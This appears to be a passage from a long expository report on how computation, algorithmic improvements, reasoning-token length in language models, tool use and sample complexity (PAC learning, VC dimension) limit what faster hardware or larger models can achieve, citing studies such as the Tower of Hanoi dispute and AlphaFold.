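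The size at which this happens can be too large to matter, as with the new proven bound on factoring time, but it was not too large in simulations of magnets. Near the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism, the number of passes needed by a program that flips one atom at a time grows roughly as the square of the grid's width. In 1987 Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced a method that flips whole clusters of atoms together, which needs hardly more passes as the grid gets wider. On a grid 1,000 atoms wide, the saving is at least on the order of 100,000-fold.

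An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly also gains more from a faster machine, which is another possible reason for the interaction in the SAT experiment. On a machine 100 times faster, a method that takes n² steps can handle ten times as many items in the same time, while one that takes n steps can handle 100 times as many.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000. For the smallest keys, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a 67 million-fold reduction. If machines doubled in speed every two years, it would take 52 years to get the same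 speedup from hardware alone.

The saving is even larger for longer keys, but the attack still takes exponential time, so those keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but would remove much of what made HAWK attractive. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, which nobody had deployed, on 29 July.

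### Learning the result of a simulation

Some programs avoid a long calculation by learning from examples to predict its result. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In principle, a computer can find the shape by simulating the forces between the atoms, but this is extremely slow. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve proteins on Anton, a supercomputer designed for such work. None of the proteins was longer than 80 amino acids, whereas many human proteins have several hundred.

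AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in the 2020 prediction contest, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories. To predict a new structure, it compares the protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the contest. It can predict a typical protein's shape on one graphics chip in minutes or hours. Training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 such chips.

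AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. This removed most of the computation but required data that had taken decades to collect. The predictions are much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences, and running AlphaFold 2 for longer does not supply the missing sequences. Researchers who study the folding process still need simulations, because AlphaFold 2 does not show how a protein reaches its final shape.

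A conventional weather forecast solves equations for the movement of air at every point of a grid. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of past weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, which is enough chip time to produce at least 1.3 million forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own learned model alongside it in February 2025.

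A learned model such as GraphCast replaces the simulation that forecasters would otherwise run for every forecast, but it still depends on simulation for its training data and starting point. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so the European Centre had used a conventional model to reconstruct the past weather that GraphCast learned from. GraphCast's forecasts also start from an estimate of the current weather made with conventional software.

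### Algorithms that pay off mainly at large scale

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much training compute it saves. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a similar period.

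Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the parameters. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, the combined gain from all those tested, including the switch to transformers, was a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total at this scale stayed below 100.

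The proposed explanation is that some improvements become more valuable as the compute budget grows. In a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many developers used before, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Suppose the error that training can remove falls as C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. To match the old method at budget C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(α/β). The ratio of old to new compute therefore grows as C^(1−α/β), just as the saving from a better sorting method grows with the length of the list.

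Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Changing how developers divide a budget between larger models and more training text gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. With a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would provide in ten years if its efficiency doubled every two years.

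The measured rate of progress therefore depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with ever larger budgets, all using a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The saving grows by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

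The result also depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. They argue that this may greatly understate progress, because the old method might need an astronomical amount of compute to match the best new results. Like Christiano's match on the old machine, their measurement compares methods at a level the old method could already reach.

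Gundlach and colleagues got their large factors by extrapolating from small models. Their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, while 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is enough to train one with about ten billion. The two main changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But researchers have spent much less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

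Ho and colleagues looked for changing exponents in their data and found the effect negligible. But their data came from published models, where newer methods usually came with larger compute budgets. This makes it hard to distinguish statistically between a method that saves more compute at large scale and steady improvement over time. The five-field study had similar trouble separating hardware from software. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the overlap between newer methods and larger budgets could reduce the estimate of 22,000 about tenfold.

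Data could account for part of the remaining difference, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training texts. Most older collections of web text differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but the creators of one newer collection claim a factor of ten. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued that most of the recent progress in this first stage of training, on large amounts of text, comes from data.

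*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large budgets and illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A alone to 100 changes nothing, raising T alone to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then bring little benefit until developers had enough compute to use it.

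But the paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. If so, a developer whose budget stopped growing might still make progress by looking for methods that work well at that size. Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that limits on computing could slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because researchers with small budgets may overlook a method whose advantage appears only at large scale.

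## How much computation language models use on harder tasks

The length of a language model's written reasoning roughly measures the inference compute it used on a task. If models worked like ordinary programs, they would write more on tasks whose running time grows faster with input size. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Complexity* and found almost no relationship between reasoning length and how fast running time grows.

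### Tokens used on twelve textbook problems

Wu and colleagues gave 12 textbook problems to five open models from 2025 with 20 to 253 billion parameters. Most problems consisted of a list of 10 to 100 numbers. Each model attempted 32 instances at each size and could not run programs, so it had to work through the problem in text.

| Task | Worst-case steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers with a given total | n³ | 1,968 |
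| Find four numbers with a total in a given range | n³ | 2,851 |
| Find three numbers with a total in a given range | n² | 2,854 |
| Make an amount A from the fewest coins of k kinds | kA | 3,404 |
| Subset sum: find any group of numbers with a given total | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Find two numbers whose total is closest to a target | n log n | 4,094 |
| Find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest total | n | 4,411 |
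| Sort the list | n log n | 5,466 |
| Find the longest increasing sequence within the list | n log n | 7,907 |
| Find the longest sequence of letters that two strings share | n² | 10,505 |
| Find four numbers whose total is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Knapsack: choose the most valuable items within a weight limit W | nW | 12,421 |

Wu and colleagues ranked the tasks by worst-case time and by number of tokens, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 across the five models.

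Sorting took about 56% more tokens than subset sum, although sorting has a fast algorithm and subset sum is NP-hard. One reason is that a sorted list has to contain every number, while many of the other tasks have short answers. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes.

Even tasks with the same worst-case growth rate can take very different numbers of tokens. Finding four numbers whose sum is closest to a target took more than five times as many tokens as finding four with an exact sum. A model can stop as soon as it finds an exact match, but to be sure that a near match is the closest, it has to rule out every other group. Larger instances were not always harder. On the closest-sum task, one model's accuracy with 10,000 tokens did not fall steadily as the list grew.

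### Whether the subset-sum instances were hard

The comparison with sorting is weak evidence about NP-hardness if the subset-sum instances were easy. Wu and colleagues print only one example, with the numbers 96, 11, 82, 59 and 54 and a target of 302, the sum of the whole list. They do not report how large the numbers were in longer lists.

If the numbers stayed below 100, a list of 80 would have about 10²⁴ subsets but fewer than 8,000 possible totals, so a typical target would have an enormous number of correct answers. A model could add numbers until it came close to the target, then swap one or two to make up the difference. A program could solve any such instance in at most about 630,000 steps by going through the list and recording which totals it can reach.

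For a list of 80 numbers, the hardest instances are those where each number has about 24 digits. At that size, there are roughly as many possible totals as subsets, so few subsets reach any particular target, and a near miss gives little help in finding an exact match.

The ranking by worst-case time has a similar problem. Knapsack and subset sum are both NP-hard, and the same kind of method solves both quickly when the weight limit or target is small. Wu and colleagues ranked knapsack by the running time of that method, nW for n items and weight limit W, but ranked subset sum by its exponential time. Models used the most tokens on knapsack, so treating both tasks as exponential would have raised the correlation.

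Complexity theory sets a minimum for the length of a model's reasoning on the worst instances. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that an ordinary computer can run a language model. If every algorithm for a task needs at least t(n) steps on inputs of size n, and the model uses about n² steps per token, then its reasoning must contain at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Otherwise, running the model would be a faster algorithm. So unless P = NP, no model can solve every instance of subset sum with a polynomial number of tokens. The argument doesn't establish how many tokens typical instances need.

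### Accuracy at each token budget

A model may write little because a task is easy or because the model stops before solving it, so Wu and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the number of tokens. They had each model write 16,000 tokens of reasoning, telling it to check its work and continue if it stopped early. They then cut the text off after 1,000 tokens, 2,000 tokens and so on, and had the model answer from each partial text.

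Wu and colleagues define a task's difficulty as one minus the average height of the curve of accuracy against token budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. A task that a model always solves within 1,000 tokens scores 0, and one that it never solves scores 1. If a model always fails below 4,000 tokens and always succeeds above that, the score is 0.5, because reaching 4,000 takes two of the four doublings from 1,000 to 16,000.

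The ranking of the 12 tasks by this measure was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.83. Rankings by plain token count were just as consistent, at 0.84. But the new measure was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. For example, telling a model not to explain its reasoning changed the ranking by token count much more than the ranking by the new measure.

The length of the correct answer predicted a task's difficulty better than worst-case time did, with an average correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.28. On 200 mathematics problems, difficulty rankings were moderately similar across models but had almost no correlation with the problems' difficulty labels, which were meant to reflect how hard people find them. An earlier language model had assigned those labels using guidelines for mathematics competitions, so they may be a poor guide to what people find hard.

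### Larger instances and larger models

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested how input size alone affects performance, using four tasks that a program can do in one pass. The tasks were to add n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, determine whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd number of ones, and read the number at a given position in a list. The researchers tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, released in January 2025, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the models on 100 instances at each of 12 input sizes, from 2 to 500 items.

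The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the instances got larger. For addition, apart from a minimum that the fitted curve allows for very long lists, it was proportional to

e^(−n/ν)

where ν is the list length at which the chance has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. The estimate of ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Sinha and colleagues' formula for long tasks gives the same pattern if the chance of a mistake on each number is about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

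Across the five models, ν grew roughly as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.85). A model twice as large could therefore add lists about 1.6 times as long with the same success rate, and one ten times as large could add lists about five times as long. The exponent was also below one for the other three tasks.

The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens to reach correct answers. Laber and colleagues suggest that each task may require a certain number of operations regardless of model size, or that training rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones. The largest model has about 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it uses about 47 times as much compute for an answer of the same length.

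Whether the largest model is worth the extra compute depends on the length of the list. Suppose every attempt uses the same number of tokens, answers for very short lists are always correct, and someone can recognise a correct answer. By the fitted curve, the smallest model then needs less compute per correct answer than the largest for lists of up to about 110 numbers. For 200 numbers, the smallest model would need about 2,000 attempts on average and the largest fewer than two, so the largest would need far less compute.

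These results cover only four simple tasks and one family of models. DeepSeek built the family from base models by two different developers, so the models may differ in more than size.

### Simple tasks that need longer reasoning

Tomlinson and colleagues show that some simple tasks need more reasoning tokens as the input gets longer. Their result assumes that a transformer can be modeled as a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which divides the input at any point and limits how much information can cross from the first part to the second.

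Information can pass from the first part of the input to the second in two ways. One is through a summary of the first part, which has a fixed number of bits and cannot depend on the second part because a transformer reads from left to right. The other is by looking up a fixed number of individual tokens in the first part. A task is BAPO-easy if some fixed limits on bits and tokens are enough to solve it for inputs of every length, wherever the input is divided, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

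Deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones is BAPO-easy, because the summary only has to contain whether the count so far is odd or even. To decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, a model needs a summary that contains the difference between the two counts so far. This takes more bits as the string grows, so the task is BAPO-hard.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove hardness by finding two inputs that the model cannot distinguish. If the summary has *a* bits and there are more than 2ᵃ possible first parts, at least two of them must have the same summary. The researchers include decoy tokens in both, placed so that they use up all the look-ups. They then add a second part that makes the correct answers different. The model gets the same information in both cases, so one of its answers must be wrong.

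Written reasoning gives the model another summary and more look-ups with each new token. But with enough decoys, the two inputs remain indistinguishable throughout any chain of reasoning that is too short. This proves that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks:

- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of a fixed number
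- deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links

All three tasks are in P, and a computer can do the first by keeping a running count. In the BAPO model, the difficulty for language models comes from moving information between distant parts of the input. The formal depth limits of transformers do not explain why the first task is hard for a language model, since a single threshold gate can compare the number of ones and zeros.

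Some BAPO-hard tasks can be solved with reasoning shorter than their input. For example, if each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, following ten of these pointers takes about ten tokens, whether the list has a hundred entries or a million.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the three tasks on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 500 inputs of each size, with sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew. At every reasoning setting, it was almost perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at the largest size, yet its accuracy at comparing ones and zeros fell to about 75%.

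On some BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding the largest number, the models were almost perfect without reasoning. With reasoning, they did not use more tokens as the input grew. But the theory does not predict every failure. The models that Laber and colleagues tested became less accurate on longer strings even when they only had to decide whether the number of ones was odd.

Models can also use many more tokens than a task requires. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on the list and network tasks at the largest size with its internal reasoning turned off and a limit of 200 words, but limits of 50 and 100 words were too short. On tasks like these, any fixed limit will eventually be too short as the input grows. Computation grows faster than the number of tokens because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. An input ten times as long may need ten times as many tokens and about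 100 times as much computation for those comparisons.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known dispute about reasoning length began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

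The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The number of reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle, then fell near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Including a correct method in the prompt did not help.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the study had measured how much text the models could or would write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a complete answer for 13 disks exceeds the study's 64,000-token limit. Some models also stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. But Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the models reached the limit.

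Shojaee and colleagues later removed the tests with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. If a model had the same chance of error on every move and made its first mistake after 40 moves on average, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, slightly less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so it apparently became more likely to make an error on each move as the puzzle grew.

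*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether output length explains models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position reached by the previous moves. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the only problem, although there were only ten trials at each size.

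Lawsen was clearly right about another of the puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the original study had counted these cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, though they noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

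Larger instances of the river puzzle can also be easier than smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time by repeating the same two moves, whereas with three seats very few sequences of moves are legal. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that a short puzzle can also be hard for a model because it may have seen few examples in training.

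Later tests also found that accuracy dropped sharply on harder puzzles, but token use did not always drop. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, and three open models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% at the easiest of four difficulty levels to 6% at the hardest, while its average token use rose from about 4,200 to 19,900. The open model Kimi K2 used about 61,300 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level and solved 1%. Longer reasoning was not enough to solve most of the hardest puzzles, though newer models may do better.

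### What changes when a model can run a program

Lawsen also asked several models from the first half of 2025 to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, the models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks is no longer than one for five, so the number of tokens a model needs to write it hardly depends on the size of the puzzle. The computer still has to carry out every move, but the program can work out each move in perhaps a few dozen operations, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion to produce a single token. An ordinary processor also makes practically no mistakes in carrying out the steps.

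Once a model can run programs, the computation it uses again grows with problem size at the rate the task requires. A short program can sort a million numbers in about a second. The model can run Concorde to plan a delivery route or a SAT solver to check a circuit. But printing the moves for a 64-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 585 years at a billion moves per second.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tools help language models on 44 kinds of computational problem, including sorting, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three. Tools can therefore make up for some of a small model's weaknesses, if the model can choose a suitable method and describe the problem correctly.

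Other kinds of tools also help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained recurrent models to use an external memory or a search command. Models using the search command solved a task on networks of 1,000 points, larger than those in training. The external memory brought a smaller improvement on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long series of logical steps itself. Standard programs for their puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. They also argue that writing more complex programs requires the same ability to follow steps reliably. This is a good reason to leave tools out of a test of reasoning, but the token counts from such tests greatly overstate the compute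 a model needs to sort a long list when it can run programs.

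## How many examples learning requires

A faster processor lets a language model that can run programs get more done, but it can't supply observations that nobody has made. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. To find out which, someone can toss it repeatedly and check whether the share of heads is closer to 50% or 51%. After 100 tosses, this test is wrong 46% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. After 10,000 tosses it is wrong about 16% of the time, and reducing the error rate to 5% takes about 27,000 tosses.

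Chance makes the share of heads in n tosses vary by about 1/(2√n). At 10,000 tosses that is half a percentage point, which is also the distance from 50% or 51% to their midpoint. Mazumdar (2016), in *COMPSCI 650 Applied Information Theory*, proves that any test needs a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε² to detect a bias of size ε, so a bias ten times smaller takes 100 times as many tosses. Brody and Verbin, in *The Coin Problem, and Pseudorandomness for Branching Programs*, consider a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount, and note that even with unlimited computation the best test is to see which side came up more often.

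### PAC learning and VC dimension

Learning a rule from examples has the same limit. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined success at this task in a framework now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner starts with a class of possible rules and receives random examples with their correct labels. It must return a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. This must hold for every possible source of examples. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that achieves this.

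The definition allows for two kinds of failure, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* why neither is avoidable. A random sample may be useless, for example if it contains only repeats of one case, so there is always some chance δ of failing altogether. Even a representative sample misses rare cases, so the definition also tolerates an error of up to ε.

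Suppose a clinic wants to learn which storage temperatures keep a vaccine usable. Each example is a vial's storage temperature and whether the vial stayed usable. Each possible rule is that vials stay usable within some interval, such as 2 °C to 8 °C.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. An interval can contain both 4 °C and 8 °C, only 4 °C, only 8 °C or neither, so intervals can label two temperatures in every possible way. They can't do this for any three temperatures, because an interval that contains the lowest and the highest must also contain the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

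Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that if a hypothesis class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, the correct labels for half of them give no information about the labels of the other half.

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters. An interval has two endpoints and a VC dimension of 2, and an upright rectangle has four sides and a VC dimension of 4. But a family of sine waves with only one parameter, the frequency, has an infinite VC dimension, because we can choose any number of points so that, for every way of labeling them, some wave produces those labels. No finite number of examples is enough to PAC-learn such a class.

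### Sample bounds with and without noise

If some rule in the class is always right, the number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. If no rule is always right, perhaps because some vials spoil for reasons unrelated to temperature, the number is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

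In this noisy case, ε is the error beyond that of the best rule in the class.

These formulas omit a constant factor, but a class with a finite number of rules gives explicit numbers. Suppose the clinic's thermometer can show 100 different readings. There are then 5,051 possible rules, including "no vial survives". A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples with probability below e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives all m examples is therefore at most 5,051 × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

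m = ln(5,051/δ) / ε

For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, 1,153 vials are enough. Making failure a thousand times less likely raises the number only to 1,844, but halving the error rate doubles it.

With noise, even the best rule makes some mistakes, so the clinic has to estimate how often each rule is wrong instead of discarding every rule that disagrees with an example. This is like estimating the bias of a coin, where getting within ε takes a number of flips proportional to 1/ε². The corresponding bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook is 2 ln(2 × 5,051/δ) / ε², or about 244,000 vials for the same ε and δ. Halving ε now quadruples the number of vials.

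### Error that more data cannot remove

Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 51% of the time should predict heads on every toss, and will still be wrong 49% of the time. This 49% is the irreducible error, the error rate of the best possible predictor. Similarly, if 20% of vials kept at 9 °C spoil, the best prediction for a vial at that temperature is that it will survive, and that prediction will be wrong 20% of the time.

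A learner's total error has two other parts. One is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best rule in the class, which would be large if, say, vaccines survived in two separate temperature ranges. The other comes from choosing the wrong rule within the class because the learner had too few examples. More examples reduce only this second part. A more flexible class may close the gap, but it has a higher VC dimension, so the learner needs more examples.

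Irreducible error also depends on what information the examples include. If the clinic recorded each vial's storage time as well as its temperature, it might predict some of the losses that had looked random. It couldn't do this by recording only the temperatures of more vials or by using more computation.

A learner can't avoid choosing a class of rules by allowing every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning method given fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which it has at least a one in seven chance of getting an eighth or more of new cases wrong. This holds even though some rule gets every case in that task right. A panel of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ possible settings, so learning what its lamp does is hopeless without some prior idea of the rule.

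### Why the bounds ignore computation

The sample bounds assume that the learner can find the rule that best fits the examples, however long the search takes. Valiant's original definition also required learning to take polynomial time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David drop that condition to treat the number of examples and the amount of computation separately.

The class of all C++ programs up to 10,000 bits long, roughly a page of code, illustrates the difference between the number of examples learning needs and the computation it takes. There are about 2^10,000 such programs. The finite-class bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so if one of the programs is always right, about 694,000 examples are enough for a 1% error rate with 99% confidence. Testing the programs one by one could mean trying about 10^3,010 of them. A faster search may exist for a particular class, but the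 sample bound doesn't show whether one does.

### Why large neural networks need fewer examples

The worst-case bounds require unrealistically many examples for a large neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a computer storing each parameter in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64d) different rules with d parameters. The finite-class bound then requires about 128d/ε² examples in the noisy case. NoisyStudent, an image classifier from 2019, had 480 million parameters. The bound requires about 25 trillion labelled images to guarantee an error rate within five percentage points of the best those parameters allow. NoisyStudent's developers had 1.2 million labelled images and about 300 million unlabelled ones, yet the classifier got only about 11.5% of test images wrong.

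One reason for the difference is that the bound covers every possible source of examples, including ones with no pattern. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image networks can memorise tens of thousands of images with randomly assigned labels. Networks that flexible have a VC dimension too large for a useful guarantee. But real photographs have patterns, and networks that could memorise the labels usually learn something that also works on new images.

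The number of examples needed also depends on the training method, because it favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simulation in which 10 of 1,000 measurements determine an outcome. A statistician who knows which 10 matter needs 15 observations to reach a given accuracy. Someone who fits all 1,000 measurements without any preference needs 1,500. A method that considers all 1,000 but favours rules that use few of them needs only 175. A statistician who picks nine of the right measurements and one wrong one does well at first, but stops improving however many observations are added.

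In this simulation, the preference for simple rules reduced the data needed far more than the computation, because the program still had to consider all 1,000 measurements. Thompson and colleagues argue that deep learning is similar, because large networks need fewer examples than their size suggests but a lot of computation to process each one.

### How a need for data becomes a need for computation

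Thompson and colleagues derive a lower limit on how fast training computation grows as performance improves. They start from the statistical result that error falls at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. They then assume that a network needs more parameters than examples, so it must also become at least four times as large. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises at least 16-fold. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, computation grows at least as the fourth power of performance. Reducing the error to a tenth would therefore take at least 10,000 times as much computation.

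The fourth power depends on each of these assumptions. Many language models now train on far more tokens than they have parameters, although developers often increase both together. A network that uses only some of its parameters for each example also needs less computation than the product implies.

The 1/√n rate is the least secure step in the argument because it applies to root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For image classifiers, Thompson and colleagues measure the share of images misclassified, which they justify by relating it to the average squared error, without the root. Average squared error falls as 1/n, so the same argument gives only a second power instead of a fourth. The noiseless PAC bound, in which examples grow as 1/ε, also gives a second power. The fourth power is therefore a rough estimate for one kind of error, not a proven minimum for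 deep learning.

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on five kinds of task and fitted a power law to each kind to see how computation had grown in practice.

| Task | Fitted power | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | 4 | 16 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | About 200 times |
| Image classification, computation per image | 9 | About 500 times |
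| Image classification, training hardware | About 14 | About 16,000 times |
| Object detection, finding names in text, translation | About 50 | About 10¹⁵ times |

Thompson and colleagues compare the fitted power of 9 for image classification with the theoretical 4. But the 9 describes the computation for a single pass through the network, which grows with the number of parameters alone and so, by their own argument, should rise as the second power. The training hardware figure, about 14, is the one comparable to the theoretical 4. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error takes about 90 times more training compute, which corresponds to a power of about 6.5.

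Irreducible error may explain part of the gap. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong, so even a perfect classifier has a 5% error rate. Going from 20% to 10% then cuts the avoidable error by a factor of three, from 15% to 5%. If computation grew as the fourth power of one divided by the avoidable error, this improvement would take 81 times as much computation. Someone who ignored the wrong labels would see the error only halve, and would calculate a power of 6.3. Translation scores typically measure overlap with a reference translation, so even a flawless translation loses points for different wording, which may help explain the extreme figure of 50.

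The fits are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the image classification figure of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9, and computation explains only 43% of the variation in performance. Curves in which computation grows exponentially with performance fit the data about as well but lead to very different forecasts. Cutting the error on ImageNet, the standard image test, from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computation under the power law, about 10¹³ times more under the exponential curve, and only 28 times more under the theoretical fourth power. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay for the two larger amounts, and concluded that further progress would require more efficient methods.

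### Learning to reason in steps

A language model that reasons before answering applies the same next-token rule many times. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that the effect of a reasoning chain's length on the number of training examples needed depends on whether the examples include the reasoning steps or only the final answer.

Suppose a model's rule depends on a secret string of ones and zeros. If the text so far matches the beginning of the string, the model writes the string's next digit. Otherwise it writes 0. Predicting one digit has a VC dimension of only 1. Now suppose the model writes 100 digits and the learner sees only the last one. If the secret string begins with 100 zeros, a prompt of one zero leads to digit 101 of the string, a prompt of two zeros leads to digit 102, and so on up to digit 200. Those 100 digits can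 be any combination of ones and zeros, so the answers to the 100 prompts can be too, and the VC dimension is 100.

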